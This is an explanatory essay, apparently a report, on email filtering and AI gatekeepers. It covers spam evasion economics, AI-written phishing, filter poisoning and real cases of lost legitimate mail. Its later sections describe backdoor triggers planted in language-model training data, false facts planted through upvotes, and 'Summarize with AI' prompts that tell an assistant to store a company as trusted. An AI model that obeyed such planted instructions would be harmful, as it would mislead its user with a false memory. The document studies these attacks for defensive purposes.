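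The forger can't easily test a message against the private information the gatekeeper has about its user. A model with no other information may accept a well-written invoice, but a gatekeeper with the supplier's bank details on file can reject it for a wrong account number, however it is worded. So a shared model is more dangerous when it judges a message by how it looks than when it compares the message with private records.

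Explanations make the problem worse. The disclosures that Marchal and colleagues want from epistemic agents would help users find mistakes, but a forger could open an account and read them too. The forger would then learn far more than the yes-or-no answers that Lowd and Meek's attack relied on. A gatekeeper could limit full explanations to those about the user's own records, but it would then explain least when the user has no other information to judge by.

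### Evasion continues while it pays

A spam campaign is worth sending if the average message earns more than it costs to send. Average earnings per message are the share of messages that get through, times the share of those that produce a sale, times the profit on a sale. A filter reduces the share that get through. The spammer can respond by sending more messages or by paying for better evasion.

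For years people could only guess at the response rate to spam. Jorgensen and colleagues repeated an estimate that a spammer could earn $25,000 from a $50 product if 0.001% of recipients responded. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured the rate by infiltrating Storm, a network of infected computers used to send spam. They ran eight of the machines that relayed instructions within the network, and used them to change the links in outgoing messages so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site.

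| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, over 26 days | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages, less than a hundredth of the estimated rate. The sales would have brought in $2,731.88. The large webmail providers were already filtering this campaign well. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about 1 in 15,000 of the pharmacy messages into the inbox, and Hotmail let in none.

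Storm's operators kept sending anyway. Kanich and colleagues had altered only about 1.5% of the network's traffic, and they estimated that the whole campaign took in around $7,000 a day. At the retail price of just under $80 per million messages, hiring someone else to send the spam would have cost about 20 times more than the sender's likely share of the income. The researchers inferred that the operators were advertising for themselves and that their profit margin was thin enough for new defences to hurt them. They also warned strongly against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns, and 28 sales is a very small sample.

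At the same retail price, 62,000 test messages would cost about $5, not counting the work of setting up and checking accounts. The pharmacy campaign earned about $8 for every million messages sent. If a better word list doubled the number of messages that got through, the extra sales would cover the $5 after roughly 630,000 messages, and Storm sent hundreds of times that many.

A filter can therefore succeed without catching everything, if evading it costs spammers more than they earn. This is much harder when each successful email earns more. One forged invoice for $20,000, if paid, would cover the cost of more than 600,000 emails at three cents each.

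### Spam and phishing written by AI

A language model can now research a stranger and write them a personal phishing email for about three cents. Lowd and Meek foresaw part of this in 2005, when they suggested that a spammer could use a language model to turn a list of good words into plausible sentences.

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on spammers' use of AI. The researchers analysed malicious and unsolicited emails that Barracuda, a security company that took part in the research, detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can be certain whether a person or AI wrote a given email, but people almost certainly wrote those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers used these earlier emails to measure how often their detector mistook human writing for AI writing, as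 Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains. By April 2025, they attributed 51% of the spam to AI. Security MEA's *Half of Emails In Spam Mailbox Were Generated By Email Scammers* gives a figure of 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier.

These are shares of the mail that Barracuda caught. If AI helps messages get past filters, the share would be higher among the messages Barracuda missed. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to correct typos and grammar, not to change their strategies. The study also found multiple versions of the same message, as one would expect if senders were testing their wording.

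Rewording alone is a weaker attack than some headlines suggest. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite old spam in less aggressive language, at 0.17 cents per email. They first removed most of the headers, and without them SpamAssassin caught only 189 of the 2,091 original spam messages. Rewording got 73.7% of those 189 past the filter. With the original headers in place, rewording got 9.4% through. Swapping suspicious words for milder ones got at most 0.4% through. The spam was nearly 20 years old, so these rates should not be taken as current.

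New messages written for one person are harder to stop. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a German university as part of its security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). For some recipients, software searched the web for their email address, and small language models running on a single graphics card turned the results into a profile and then an email.

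| Type of email | Emails sent | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personal, written by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personal, written by an expert | 100 | 24.2% |

AI made little difference to the generic emails. Its advantage was in making personal ones cheap, at about 50 cents for each additional click. The expert did much better, but needed about seven minutes per email, and this result is based on only 24 clicks. Czybik and colleagues regard 10% as a lower bound, because the university had warned everyone that a test was coming and stronger models were available. Oddly, people with the most information about themselves online were the least likely to click. When the models had more material, they paraphrased more and used fewer concrete details.

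The university had told its spam filter to let these emails through, so the click rates don't measure evasion. When the researchers ran 3,949 of the emails through the filter, it flagged only one. The links led to a harmless training page, though, so a filter that followed them would have found nothing wrong. Czybik and colleagues note that the filter could have caught the campaign by its sender names once someone had noticed the pattern.

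Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found that 54% of people clicked on emails written by AI, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. But with 101 participants divided among four groups, the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference between AI and experts. They estimate that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. An earlier version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), estimated that AI becomes more profitable than human experts at about 5,000 targets, including the cost of building the tool. It cautioned that large profits might last only until people and companies adapt.

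Defenders can use language models too, and there is good reason to think this will help, because a scammer can easily reword a message but still has to ask for money, a password or a click. In a collection of scam text messages posted on Reddit, *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) found that more than 95% resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure. A filter that counts words would struggle with these, while a model that recognises the request might not. But real suppliers ask for money as well. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two language models on real emails and reworded versions of them. The models were good at detecting phishing, but their performance depended on having information such as the sender, and they had trouble telling spam from legitimate mail.

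Heiding and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly, with no false positives. Even if all 381 had been legitimate, that result would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 0.8%, far above what Microsoft promises its customers. Accuracy on a fixed set of emails also poorly predicts how a model will do against a sender who can query it first. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of their two filters, yet a spammer who could test messages against it needed to add only nine words.

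## Poisoned training data: how an attacker makes a filter block real mail

Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective against added innocent words. But a filter that retrains on new mail also learns from whatever an attacker sends. Poisoning means corrupting this training data so that the filter later misjudges mail. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an outsider could poison a filter so that it rejected its owner's real mail.

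An attacker might want a filter to block real mail for two reasons. The first is to get adverts seen, because an owner whose filter blocks enough legitimate mail will switch it off or start searching the spam folder. The second is to hide a particular message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a company that is bidding for a contract and doesn't want the customer to receive its competitors' bids.

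They tested the idea on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. It scores words much as Graham's filter did, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels messages scoring up to .15 as legitimate, those above .9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure".

### Correct labels, wrong lessons

The attacker sends the victim spam full of words that legitimate mail is likely to contain. When the victim labels it as spam, the filter learns that those words are signs of spam.

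Suppose SpamBayes has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a certain word occurs in 20 of the legitimate ones and 2 of the spam. Leaving aside a small correction for rare words, the word's spam score is about .09. After the filter trains on 101 attack messages containing the word as spam, the score rises to about .83. A common word that had occurred in 2,000 messages of each kind would move only from .50 to .51. So the attack most affects the scores of uncommon words, such as technical terms, that used to mark mail as legitimate.

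All the labels in this attack are correct, so more careful labelling would not help. Most people also would not know which messages to keep out of the training data. In the thesis *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) thought that only the most sophisticated users would have any idea whether a given spam message could damage their filter.

Nelson and colleagues classify attacks on learning systems along three axes:

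| Axis | One kind of attack | The other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker changes what the filter learns from | Exploratory: the attacker only sends messages and observes the filter's decisions |
| Type of error | Integrity: the attacker wants false negatives, so that spam gets in | Availability: the attacker wants false positives, so that legitimate mail is lost |
| Specificity | Targeted: the attacker cares about one message or one type of message | Indiscriminate: the attacker wants errors on a broad class of mail |

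The axes are independent, so there are eight combinations. A good-word attack aims at integrity and is exploratory, because the spammer changes the spam without changing the filter. Both attacks on SpamBayes were causative and aimed at availability.

### Making the whole filter useless

For the indiscriminate attack, Nelson and colleagues put an entire dictionary into each message. One version used the 98,568 words of a spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet posts, which included slang and common misspellings. They drew the victim's mail from a public research collection based on emails from the energy company Enron, and trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam.

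The Usenet version of the attack used 101 messages, about 1% of the training set, and made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would then gain nothing by keeping the filter.

The attack was larger than the figure of 1% suggests. Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 attack messages contained 6.4 to 7 times as many tokens as all the original mail. Even the 101 messages must therefore have contained more than three times as many. If SpamBayes had read only the first 900 words of each message, an attacker would have needed at least 100 times as many messages to cover the Usenet list equally often, or about as many as the victim's whole training set. A careful attacker could have sent fewer by including only the most useful words, but a length limit would still have made the attack much harder.

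### Hiding one message

The targeted attack needs far fewer words, because the attacker only has to guess what one future message will contain. To block a rival's bid, the attacker might send spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff.

Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate messages as targets and trained SpamBayes on an inbox of 5,000 others, half of them spam. They then added 300 attack messages, about 6% of the inbox's size (the paper gives 16%, which doesn't match its own figures). When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently. Partial knowledge is enough because the attack greatly raises the spam scores of the guessed words and only slightly lowers the scores of the target's other words.

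The size of the effect is uncertain, even for SpamBayes. Nelson and colleagues report that the filter misclassified the target message 32% of the time when the attacker used 100 attack messages and guessed half the target's words. Barreno reran the experiment under what appear to be the same conditions and reports a rate of nearly 100%. One difference is that Barreno made sure the technical headers of the attack messages matched their contents, which may have helped the filter read them properly.

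The user soon notices an indiscriminate attack because mail goes missing. After a targeted attack, the filter still handles all other mail as well as before. To the customer, it looks as if one company didn't bid, and there is no particular reason to check the spam folder.

### Two defences, and the attack that neither stops

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, tests each message before the filter learns from it:

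1. Train a filter on 20 messages from the existing pool, and a second filter on the same 20 plus the new message.
2. Have both filters classify 50 other messages from the pool, and compare their errors.
3. Repeat this with five random samples, and discard the new message if it clearly made the results worse.

In a preliminary test, RONI identified every dictionary message and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Training on only 20 messages probably made the dictionary messages easier to detect, since one bad message has far more influence among 20 than among 10,000.

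RONI could not distinguish the targeted attack from ordinary spam. The attack affects a message that has not arrived yet, so testing on old mail may not reveal it.

The other defence leaves the poisoned messages in the training set and moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the spam may still score higher. The defence trains the filter on half the mail, scores the other half and sets new thresholds where they best separate the two kinds. With this defence, SpamBayes never classified legitimate mail as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it also labelled almost all the spam "unsure", even when attack messages were only 1% of the inbox, so the user would have to sort out the spam by hand.

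### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

Two years earlier, Graham-Cumming (2006) had reviewed the evidence in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* and concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". He noticed that people's opinions depended on what they sold. Two companies with non-Bayesian filters said poisoning worked, while Graham and a company with a Bayesian filter said it didn't. Graham-Cumming had an interest too, since he worked on POPFile, a Bayesian filter.

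He counted good-word attacks as poisoning, and most of the work he reviewed was about getting spam delivered. The exception was a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. In two tests, the filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. In the first test, the share of flagged messages that were legitimate roughly doubled, from 16% to 33%, though a filter with 84% precision was already poor. They suggested ignoring common words, or giving a neutral score to any word an outsider could guess. That would weaken a dictionary attack but do less against a competitor who knows the victim's business.

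Graham-Cumming also tried his own attack, which filled the filter's records with meaningless words so that every real spam word would count for less. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 pieces of spam delivered, and the filter became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. This result supports his verdict on that attack but is weaker evidence about poisoning in general. Nelson and colleagues later needed only 101 poisoned messages, though these were very long.

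Neither paper shows what attackers were doing. Better evidence comes from large providers, where attackers poison the filter with false reports. Microsoft's *A bit more on the spam chief interview* quotes Yahoo's head of anti-spam as saying that a "not spam" click sends "a powerful signal" that the filter has made a mistake, which gives spammers a reason to fake such clicks. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider. It found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own mail, and it identified 1.1 million accounts that might have been involved.

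Attackers also made at least four large attempts to poison Gmail's filter with false "not spam" reports between late November 2017 and early 2018, according to Bursztein's account of Google's defences, *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). These attackers wanted spam let in, but Bursztein also saw people abuse feedback systems to get good content penalised, for revenge or to harm a competitor. His examples come from outside email, such as the thousands of one-star ratings that users of the forum 4chan gave CNN's app in 2017.

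There is little evidence that anyone has used poisoning to block real mail, but a successful targeted attack would leave few traces, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove much. The attack was designed for a filter that trains on the mail of one person or organisation. At a large provider, 300 messages would be a tiny fraction of the training data, so the original method has probably become less useful as people moved to pooled filters.

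Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data, comparing each new version of the filter with the old one on the same traffic, and not launching a version that fails on a fixed set of known examples. Like RONI, the last two measures test the filter on mail the provider already has, so they could miss an attack on one future message. He also advises against penalising anyone based on reports alone.

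### What an AI gatekeeper learns from

An AI gatekeeper has more than one source that an attacker might poison:

| Source | Who can tamper with it | Who is affected | Can the user inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training data | Anyone who publishes text online | Everyone who uses the model | No |
| Users' reports | Anyone with an account | Everyone, if the provider pools the reports | Only their own |
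| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the assistant reads | One user | Usually |

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports how much text an attacker would need to poison a language model. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase.

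A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. In fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

Barreno found that the size of SpamBayes's training set made little difference when the percentage of attack messages stayed the same, so a filter with ten times as much mail would need about ten times as many attack messages to mislead it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a language model's predictions of ordinary text also got worse as the corrupted fraction of its training data grew. A larger training set therefore makes it harder to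 spoil the whole model, but it may give little protection against a hidden trigger. The likely reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does nothing to contradict the poisoned documents.

A trigger that makes a model produce gibberish is much simpler than one that makes a gatekeeper accept a particular forger's mail. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive the further training that models get before release, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened a similar trigger. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models, and that earlier work found more complex behaviours harder to implant.

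The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text posted in website comment sections would get that far. Of the pages sampled, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers simulated adding text there, 71.9% of it was kept when the pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of the text that was kept passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates, an attacker would succeed on about 0.13% of pages and would have to try nearly 190,000 to place 250 documents. That is feasible with automated posting, although the estimate assumes that the attacker can post wherever there are comments.

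Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one well-known company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models came to prefer the favoured company, but training them to follow instructions removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has acted. Inspecting the data may not be enough, though. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The paper recommends auditing the trained model as well.

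**Users' reports.** Many AI companies also train their models on users' ratings of answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one ordinary user could plant false facts this way. The user gets the model to produce a false statement some of the time and upvotes it whenever it appears. A few hundred upvotes were enough to make the model repeat the falsehood in other conversations, while its general abilities stayed about the same.

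These were simulations on models with 7 billion parameters, and in the main experiments 10% of the feedback was poisoned. A large company would have far more honest feedback, and could limit each user's share of it, as Bursztein recommends. But if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage, as Souly and colleagues found, honest feedback may dilute the attack less than expected.

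Companies can't easily do without users' reports. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that models fixed specific problems in their answers much more often when they had the user's feedback. When a fix depended on that feedback, language models acting as judges often preferred the uncorrected answer. An AI gatekeeper has the same difficulty when a user marks an odd-looking invoice as real after phoning the supplier to check. If another model screens the reports for signs of poisoning, it may throw out the most useful ones.

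**Stored memory.** Many assistants keep notes about their user from one conversation to the next, and companies are already trying to add to those notes. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of links found in email traffic and identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies intended to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Most were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

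All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. They could use free, ready-made tools advertised as helping websites "build presence in AI memory". In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, security expert Schneier (2026) compares the practice to search-engine optimisation and expects it to become "big business".

Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many assistants stored the recommendation. Success varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported methods no longer worked on Microsoft's own assistant. Other tests suggest that the problem remains serious. The Russian news report *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* ("One email, and your AI assistant is already lying to you"; Antipov, 2026) describes an attack that plants a false memory with a single email. Even a model trained to ignore outside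 instructions stored the false information in 49% of cases.

An assistant's memory is easier to check than a model's training data. Most assistants let users read and delete stored entries, and Microsoft advises people to do this regularly. But it also expects that many users won't suspect anything or know where to look. An entry that names a company as a trusted source looks much like a preference the user might have expressed months ago.

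The companies Microsoft caught were promoting themselves, but an attacker could also plant a false memory that a competitor's messages are fraudulent. The gatekeeper would then block real mail, as SpamBayes did after the targeted attack, but the attacker would not need 300 messages.

Poisoned memory could also defeat a gatekeeper that checks invoices against the bank details it has on file. If an earlier email has changed a supplier's account number in those records, a forged invoice will match them and the supplier's real invoice will look forged. The gatekeeper should record where each detail came from and replace a bank account number only after the user has confirmed the change with the supplier.

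## Legitimate mail lost when a large filter errs

Even a very accurate filter loses a lot of real mail if it handles enough messages. A provider handling a billion legitimate messages would lose 600,000 at the 0.06% false positive rate that Graham measured on his own mail, and 4,000 at the rate of 1 in 250,000 that Microsoft promises its customers.

If errors fell at random, most people could tolerate either rate. Someone who gets 50 legitimate messages a day would lose about one a month at Graham's rate and one every 14 years at Microsoft's. A sender who got no reply could resend the message, and even at Graham's rate the chance of losing both copies would be about 1 in 2.8 million.

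But a faulty rule blocks every message that fits it, so errors aren't random, and the second copy fails for the same reason as the first. Suppose a small country sends 600,000 of the provider's billion messages, and the filter blocks all of those and no others. The average error rate is still 0.06%, but customers with family in that country get none of their relatives' email.

### Verizon blocks mail from Europe, 2004–2005

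On 22 December 2004, the American internet provider Verizon installed filters that refused mail from many large European providers, as well as from China and New Zealand. Verizon had about four million internet customers, according to EDRi's *Verizon blocks European e-mail* (2005). O'Reilly's *Verizon pays for spam blockade* (2006) describes how the company blocked large ranges of internet addresses at once, which cut off entire countries.

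Michael Boni, a lawyer for customers who sued, believed that Verizon blocked mail from some regions because its servers could not handle the mail and spam arriving before the holidays. But a Verizon spokeswoman said in Redmond Channel Partner's *Verizon Offers Refunds to Customers for Spam Filter Snafus* (2006) that the filters were not designed to target any region.

People outside Verizon had to work out what was happening. One sender described the block on a mailing list of RIPE, a forum for European network operators, after testing it with a server that had never been on a major blocklist. The sender could still email Verizon's staff, who used a different domain that accepted European mail, but Verizon denied that there was a block. By 10 January the press was covering it. Verizon's media relations manager told Wired that he didn't know when it would end, and suggested phoning about anything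 really important.

A customer sued that month, and Verizon later changed its filters. In April 2006 the company proposed paying customers $3.50 for each month they had missed legitimate mail, up to $21 for mail from Europe and $28 for mail from Asia. The seven people who brought the case would get $1,000 each and their lawyers $1.4 million, according to Chief Marketer's *Verizon Settles Over Spam Blocking*. The settlement still needed a judge's approval.

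One of the seven, a lawyer with British clients, could easily have lost more than $28 because of a single missing message. Customers usually couldn't know they had missed mail unless the sender told them.

### SpamAssassin penalises the year 2010

One of SpamAssassin's rules penalised dates "grossly in the future", which its author had defined as any year from 2010 to 2099. As a result, from 1 January 2010 the filter raised the spam score of most incoming mail by up to 3.6 points, as O'Shea (2010) told users in *NOTICE*.

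LinuxSecurity's *SpamAssassin's new year hangover* gives the penalty as 3.2 points. That had the same effect as lowering the default threshold from 5 points to 1.8, so legitimate messages that had scored 2 or 3 for harmless oddities now counted as spam.

Mike Cardwell, a British developer, noticed the bug almost at once. He saw that a legitimate email had an unusually high score, checked the rules behind the score and found the one about dates (Cardwell, 2010, *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug*). The project released a corrected rule at about 19:00 UTC on 1 January. O'Shea apologised but did not estimate how much mail the rule had affected.

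The developers had known about the problem since a comment on an earlier bug report, Apache SpamAssassin's *DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX overlaps with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX*, warned that the rule would start to match legitimate mail in 14 months. The comment recommended an early fix because many people rarely update their software. A developer corrected the rule in the project's own files in 2009, but nobody sent the correction to users. One of the developers admitted that they were at fault in Apache SpamAssassin's *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later* (2010).

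Releasing the fix didn't end the problem everywhere. Some servers had a second copy of the old rule from another source. One administrator installed the new rules on 9 January and still saw the penalty on every message, apparently because he had been restarting the wrong program.

Tests on old mail would not have revealed the fault. Hardly any legitimate message sent before 2010 was dated 2010 or later, so the rule would have seemed to make almost no mistakes.

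### Microsoft's errors, 2025–2026

Microsoft filters mail for organisations through Exchange Online and for individuals through Outlook.com and Hotmail. Its filters made at least four large errors between April 2025 and November 2026. The table's details come from TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025), Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) and Heaton's *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC* (2026).

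| Dates | Legitimate mail affected | Cause, according to Microsoft | What the filter did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–24 April 2025 | Mail from Adobe, especially with links to its sites | A machine-learning model found it similar to spam | Marked it as spam |
| 25 April to about 1 May 2025 | Mail from Gmail accounts | A faulty machine-learning model | Quarantined it |
| 5–12 February 2026 | Mail containing certain links | An updated rule meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing | Quarantined it |
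| 6–9 November 2026 | Mail to Outlook.com and Hotmail, mostly from domains without a DMARC record | An update to the spam rules | Refused it |

Microsoft ended the Gmail error by reverting to an earlier version of the model. Customers did not necessarily learn of the fault from Microsoft. On 30 April an administrator asked about the quarantined messages in a Microsoft forum post, janakkhadka (2025), *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*. Another user identified the incident the next day, and janakkhadka replied that it had not initially appeared on their organisation's status page.

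The February error lasted more than a week. The filter treated thousands of legitimate web addresses as phishing links, and other bugs delayed Microsoft's attempts to undo the change, according to the news summary *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026). Microsoft had not disclosed how many users were affected. Administrators also received false alerts that someone had clicked on a malicious link. An administrator who was unsure about a quarantined message could easily have taken such an alert as confirmation that the message was malicious.

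In November the filter mostly refused mail from domains without a DMARC record, a public setting that tells receiving servers what to do with mail that fails sender checks. Microsoft's published rules require the record only from domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer mailboxes, but the filter also refused single replies from small offices. Heaton reports that MailRoute, an email security firm, saw refusals on 5 November, a day before the start time Microsoft gave. Another firm, DMARKOFF, sent a message to 16 mailboxes from a domain without the record, and all 16 refused it. They all accepted the same message after the firm added the most basic record possible.

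That test makes the missing record the likely trigger, but Capstone Technologies Group's *Microsoft Email Security Blocks Legitimate Business Mail Unexpectedly* reports that some domains with all the recommended records also had mail refused.

### Who can discover a lost message

| What the filter does | What the sender learns | What the recipient can find | How to recover the message |
|---|---|---|---|
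| Rejects it with an error notice | That it failed, and perhaps why | Nothing | The sender sends it again |
| Puts it in a spam folder or quarantine | Nothing | The message, if someone looks in time | The recipient or an administrator releases it |
| Accepts it and deletes it silently | Nothing | Nothing | From a backup, if there is one |

A sender who gets a rejection notice knows what the message was and can phone the recipient instead, but the notice can be misleading. In November 2026, many senders got notices that their mail lacked SPF, DKIM or DMARC records. Most of the refused domains that MailRoute saw did have a working SPF record, which lists the servers allowed to send a domain's mail. The fault was also intermittent, so some senders got through on a second attempt and may have dismissed the first failure as a glitch, as Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have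 arrived* points out.

A filter can also refuse mail without giving a reason. Clark (2005), in *VerizonWireless.com Mail Blacklists*, complained that Verizon Wireless was dropping connections with no error code. The company had apparently blocked Clark's entire internet provider for sending too much spam. Clark got the block lifted only after another member of the mailing list put him in touch with someone at Verizon Wireless.

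When a filter quarantines a message, the sender isn't notified, but the message is kept. Microsoft could therefore deliver the mail it had wrongly quarantined in February. In November it had refused mail instead, so it could only stop refusing new mail and leave senders to resend the rest. A spam folder also keeps messages, but the recipient has to look there, and Google engineers complained that many Gmail users hardly ever do.

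### A court order that the lawyers never saw

Silent deletion is the hardest error to discover, and a Florida case shows how expensive it can be. In March 2014, a court ordered the Emerald Coast Utilities Authority to pay its opponent's legal fees, which The Law for Lawyers Today (2017) puts at $1 million. The court clerk emailed the order to the authority's law firm, Odom & Barlow, whose server accepted it. The lawyers said they did not receive a copy until it was too late to appeal.

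They asked the trial court to reissue the order so that they could appeal in time. The court refused, and the Florida District Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017). The firm had set its filter to delete suspected spam permanently without telling anyone. Its IT consultant had warned that the filter was very unreliable, but the firm turned down an outside filtering service because it didn't want to pay for it.

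The server kept no logs, to save disk space, and the firm had no backups, so nobody could prove that the filter had deleted the order. The consultant thought it possible, and the other experts agreed it was at least probable that the server had received the email. The appeal court found that the firm had made "a conscious decision to use a defective email system" to save money, which the law does not excuse.

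The opposing lawyers revealed the problem by accident when their paralegal contacted Odom & Barlow about fees that had not arrived after 30 days. Odom & Barlow asked for copies of the orders. The opposing side had received the same email, but its paralegal had also checked the court's website every three weeks while waiting for the ruling. The appeal court said Odom & Barlow would have learned of the order in time if it had done the same.

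The client bore the loss, unless it later recovered the money from its lawyers. It lost the chance to challenge the order because of filter settings it had not chosen, though an appeal might have failed anyway. A spam folder might not have helped, since the Florida court cited an earlier federal ruling that letting court messages go to the spam folder was also inexcusable.

### How an AI gatekeeper could reveal its errors

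An AI gatekeeper should keep the original of everything it blocks, along with the reasons for blocking it and the version of the model that made the decision. Cardwell was able to find SpamAssassin's faulty rule from just one email because the software listed the rules behind each score. The experts in Florida examined the firm's server and five of its computers but still could not be sure what had happened.

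The gatekeeper also has to keep blocked items long enough for someone to notice they are missing. The paralegal in Florida contacted the firm at least four weeks after the clerk emailed the order, so a folder that deleted messages after 30 days might no longer have contained it.

If a model turns out to be faulty, the provider can run a corrected version on everything the faulty one blocked. But delivering a message late may not undo the harm. If a gatekeeper labeled a supplier's invoice fake, its user may have stopped dealing with the supplier, so the gatekeeper should also notify the user that the earlier judgment was wrong.

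Random checks would help find such faults. If the gatekeeper showed its user a random 5% of what it blocks, the user would probably not see any particular genuine message. But if a faulty rule blocked 50 genuine messages, the user would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one. A provider can do much better by checking across many users and looking for sudden increases in blocked items from one country, sender or date.

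Checking a sample of messages works less well for authenticity than for unwanted mail, because the user may have to call the supplier to find out whether an invoice is genuine. A second gatekeeper running on the same model is a poor substitute for the call, because it would probably make the same mistake.

A gatekeeper with access to its user's calendar and records could also look for expected messages that haven't arrived. If the user is waiting for a court order, it could check the court's website every few days, as the opposing paralegal did every few weeks. That wouldn't help with messages the user has no reason to expect.

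Often only the sender of a lost message knows that it is missing, so the gatekeeper would have to send rejection notices. But a forger could also use these notices to learn whether the filter had blocked a message, and Lowd and Meek's attack relied on that yes-or-no answer. The gatekeeper could limit notices to people its user already knows, but then an honest stranger, such as Graham's correspondent in Egypt, would never find out that the filter had blocked their message.

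## Gmail and the mail of American political campaigns

In 2020, Gmail sent two-thirds of the Republican campaign emails in a university study to the spam folder, but less than a tenth of the Democratic ones. Microsoft and SpamAssassin's developers admitted that their filters had caught legitimate mail by mistake, but Google has made no such admission about Gmail's treatment of this campaign mail. Republican committees have since taken their complaints to two federal agencies and two courts, none of which has established why the filter treated the two parties' emails differently.

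### A study with 102 invented subscribers

The figures come from *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022). Computer scientists at North Carolina State University created 34 accounts on each of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They subscribed the accounts to mail from 2 presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates, and collected 318,108 emails between 1 July and 30 November 2020. They left 22 of the accounts on each service untouched to see how the filters behaved without user input.

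| Service | Republican mail marked as spam | Democratic mail marked as spam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 67.6% | 8.2% | 59.4 points, against Republicans |
| Outlook | 75.4% | 95.8% | 20.4 points, against Democrats |
| Yahoo | Not stated | Not stated | 14.2 points, against Democrats |

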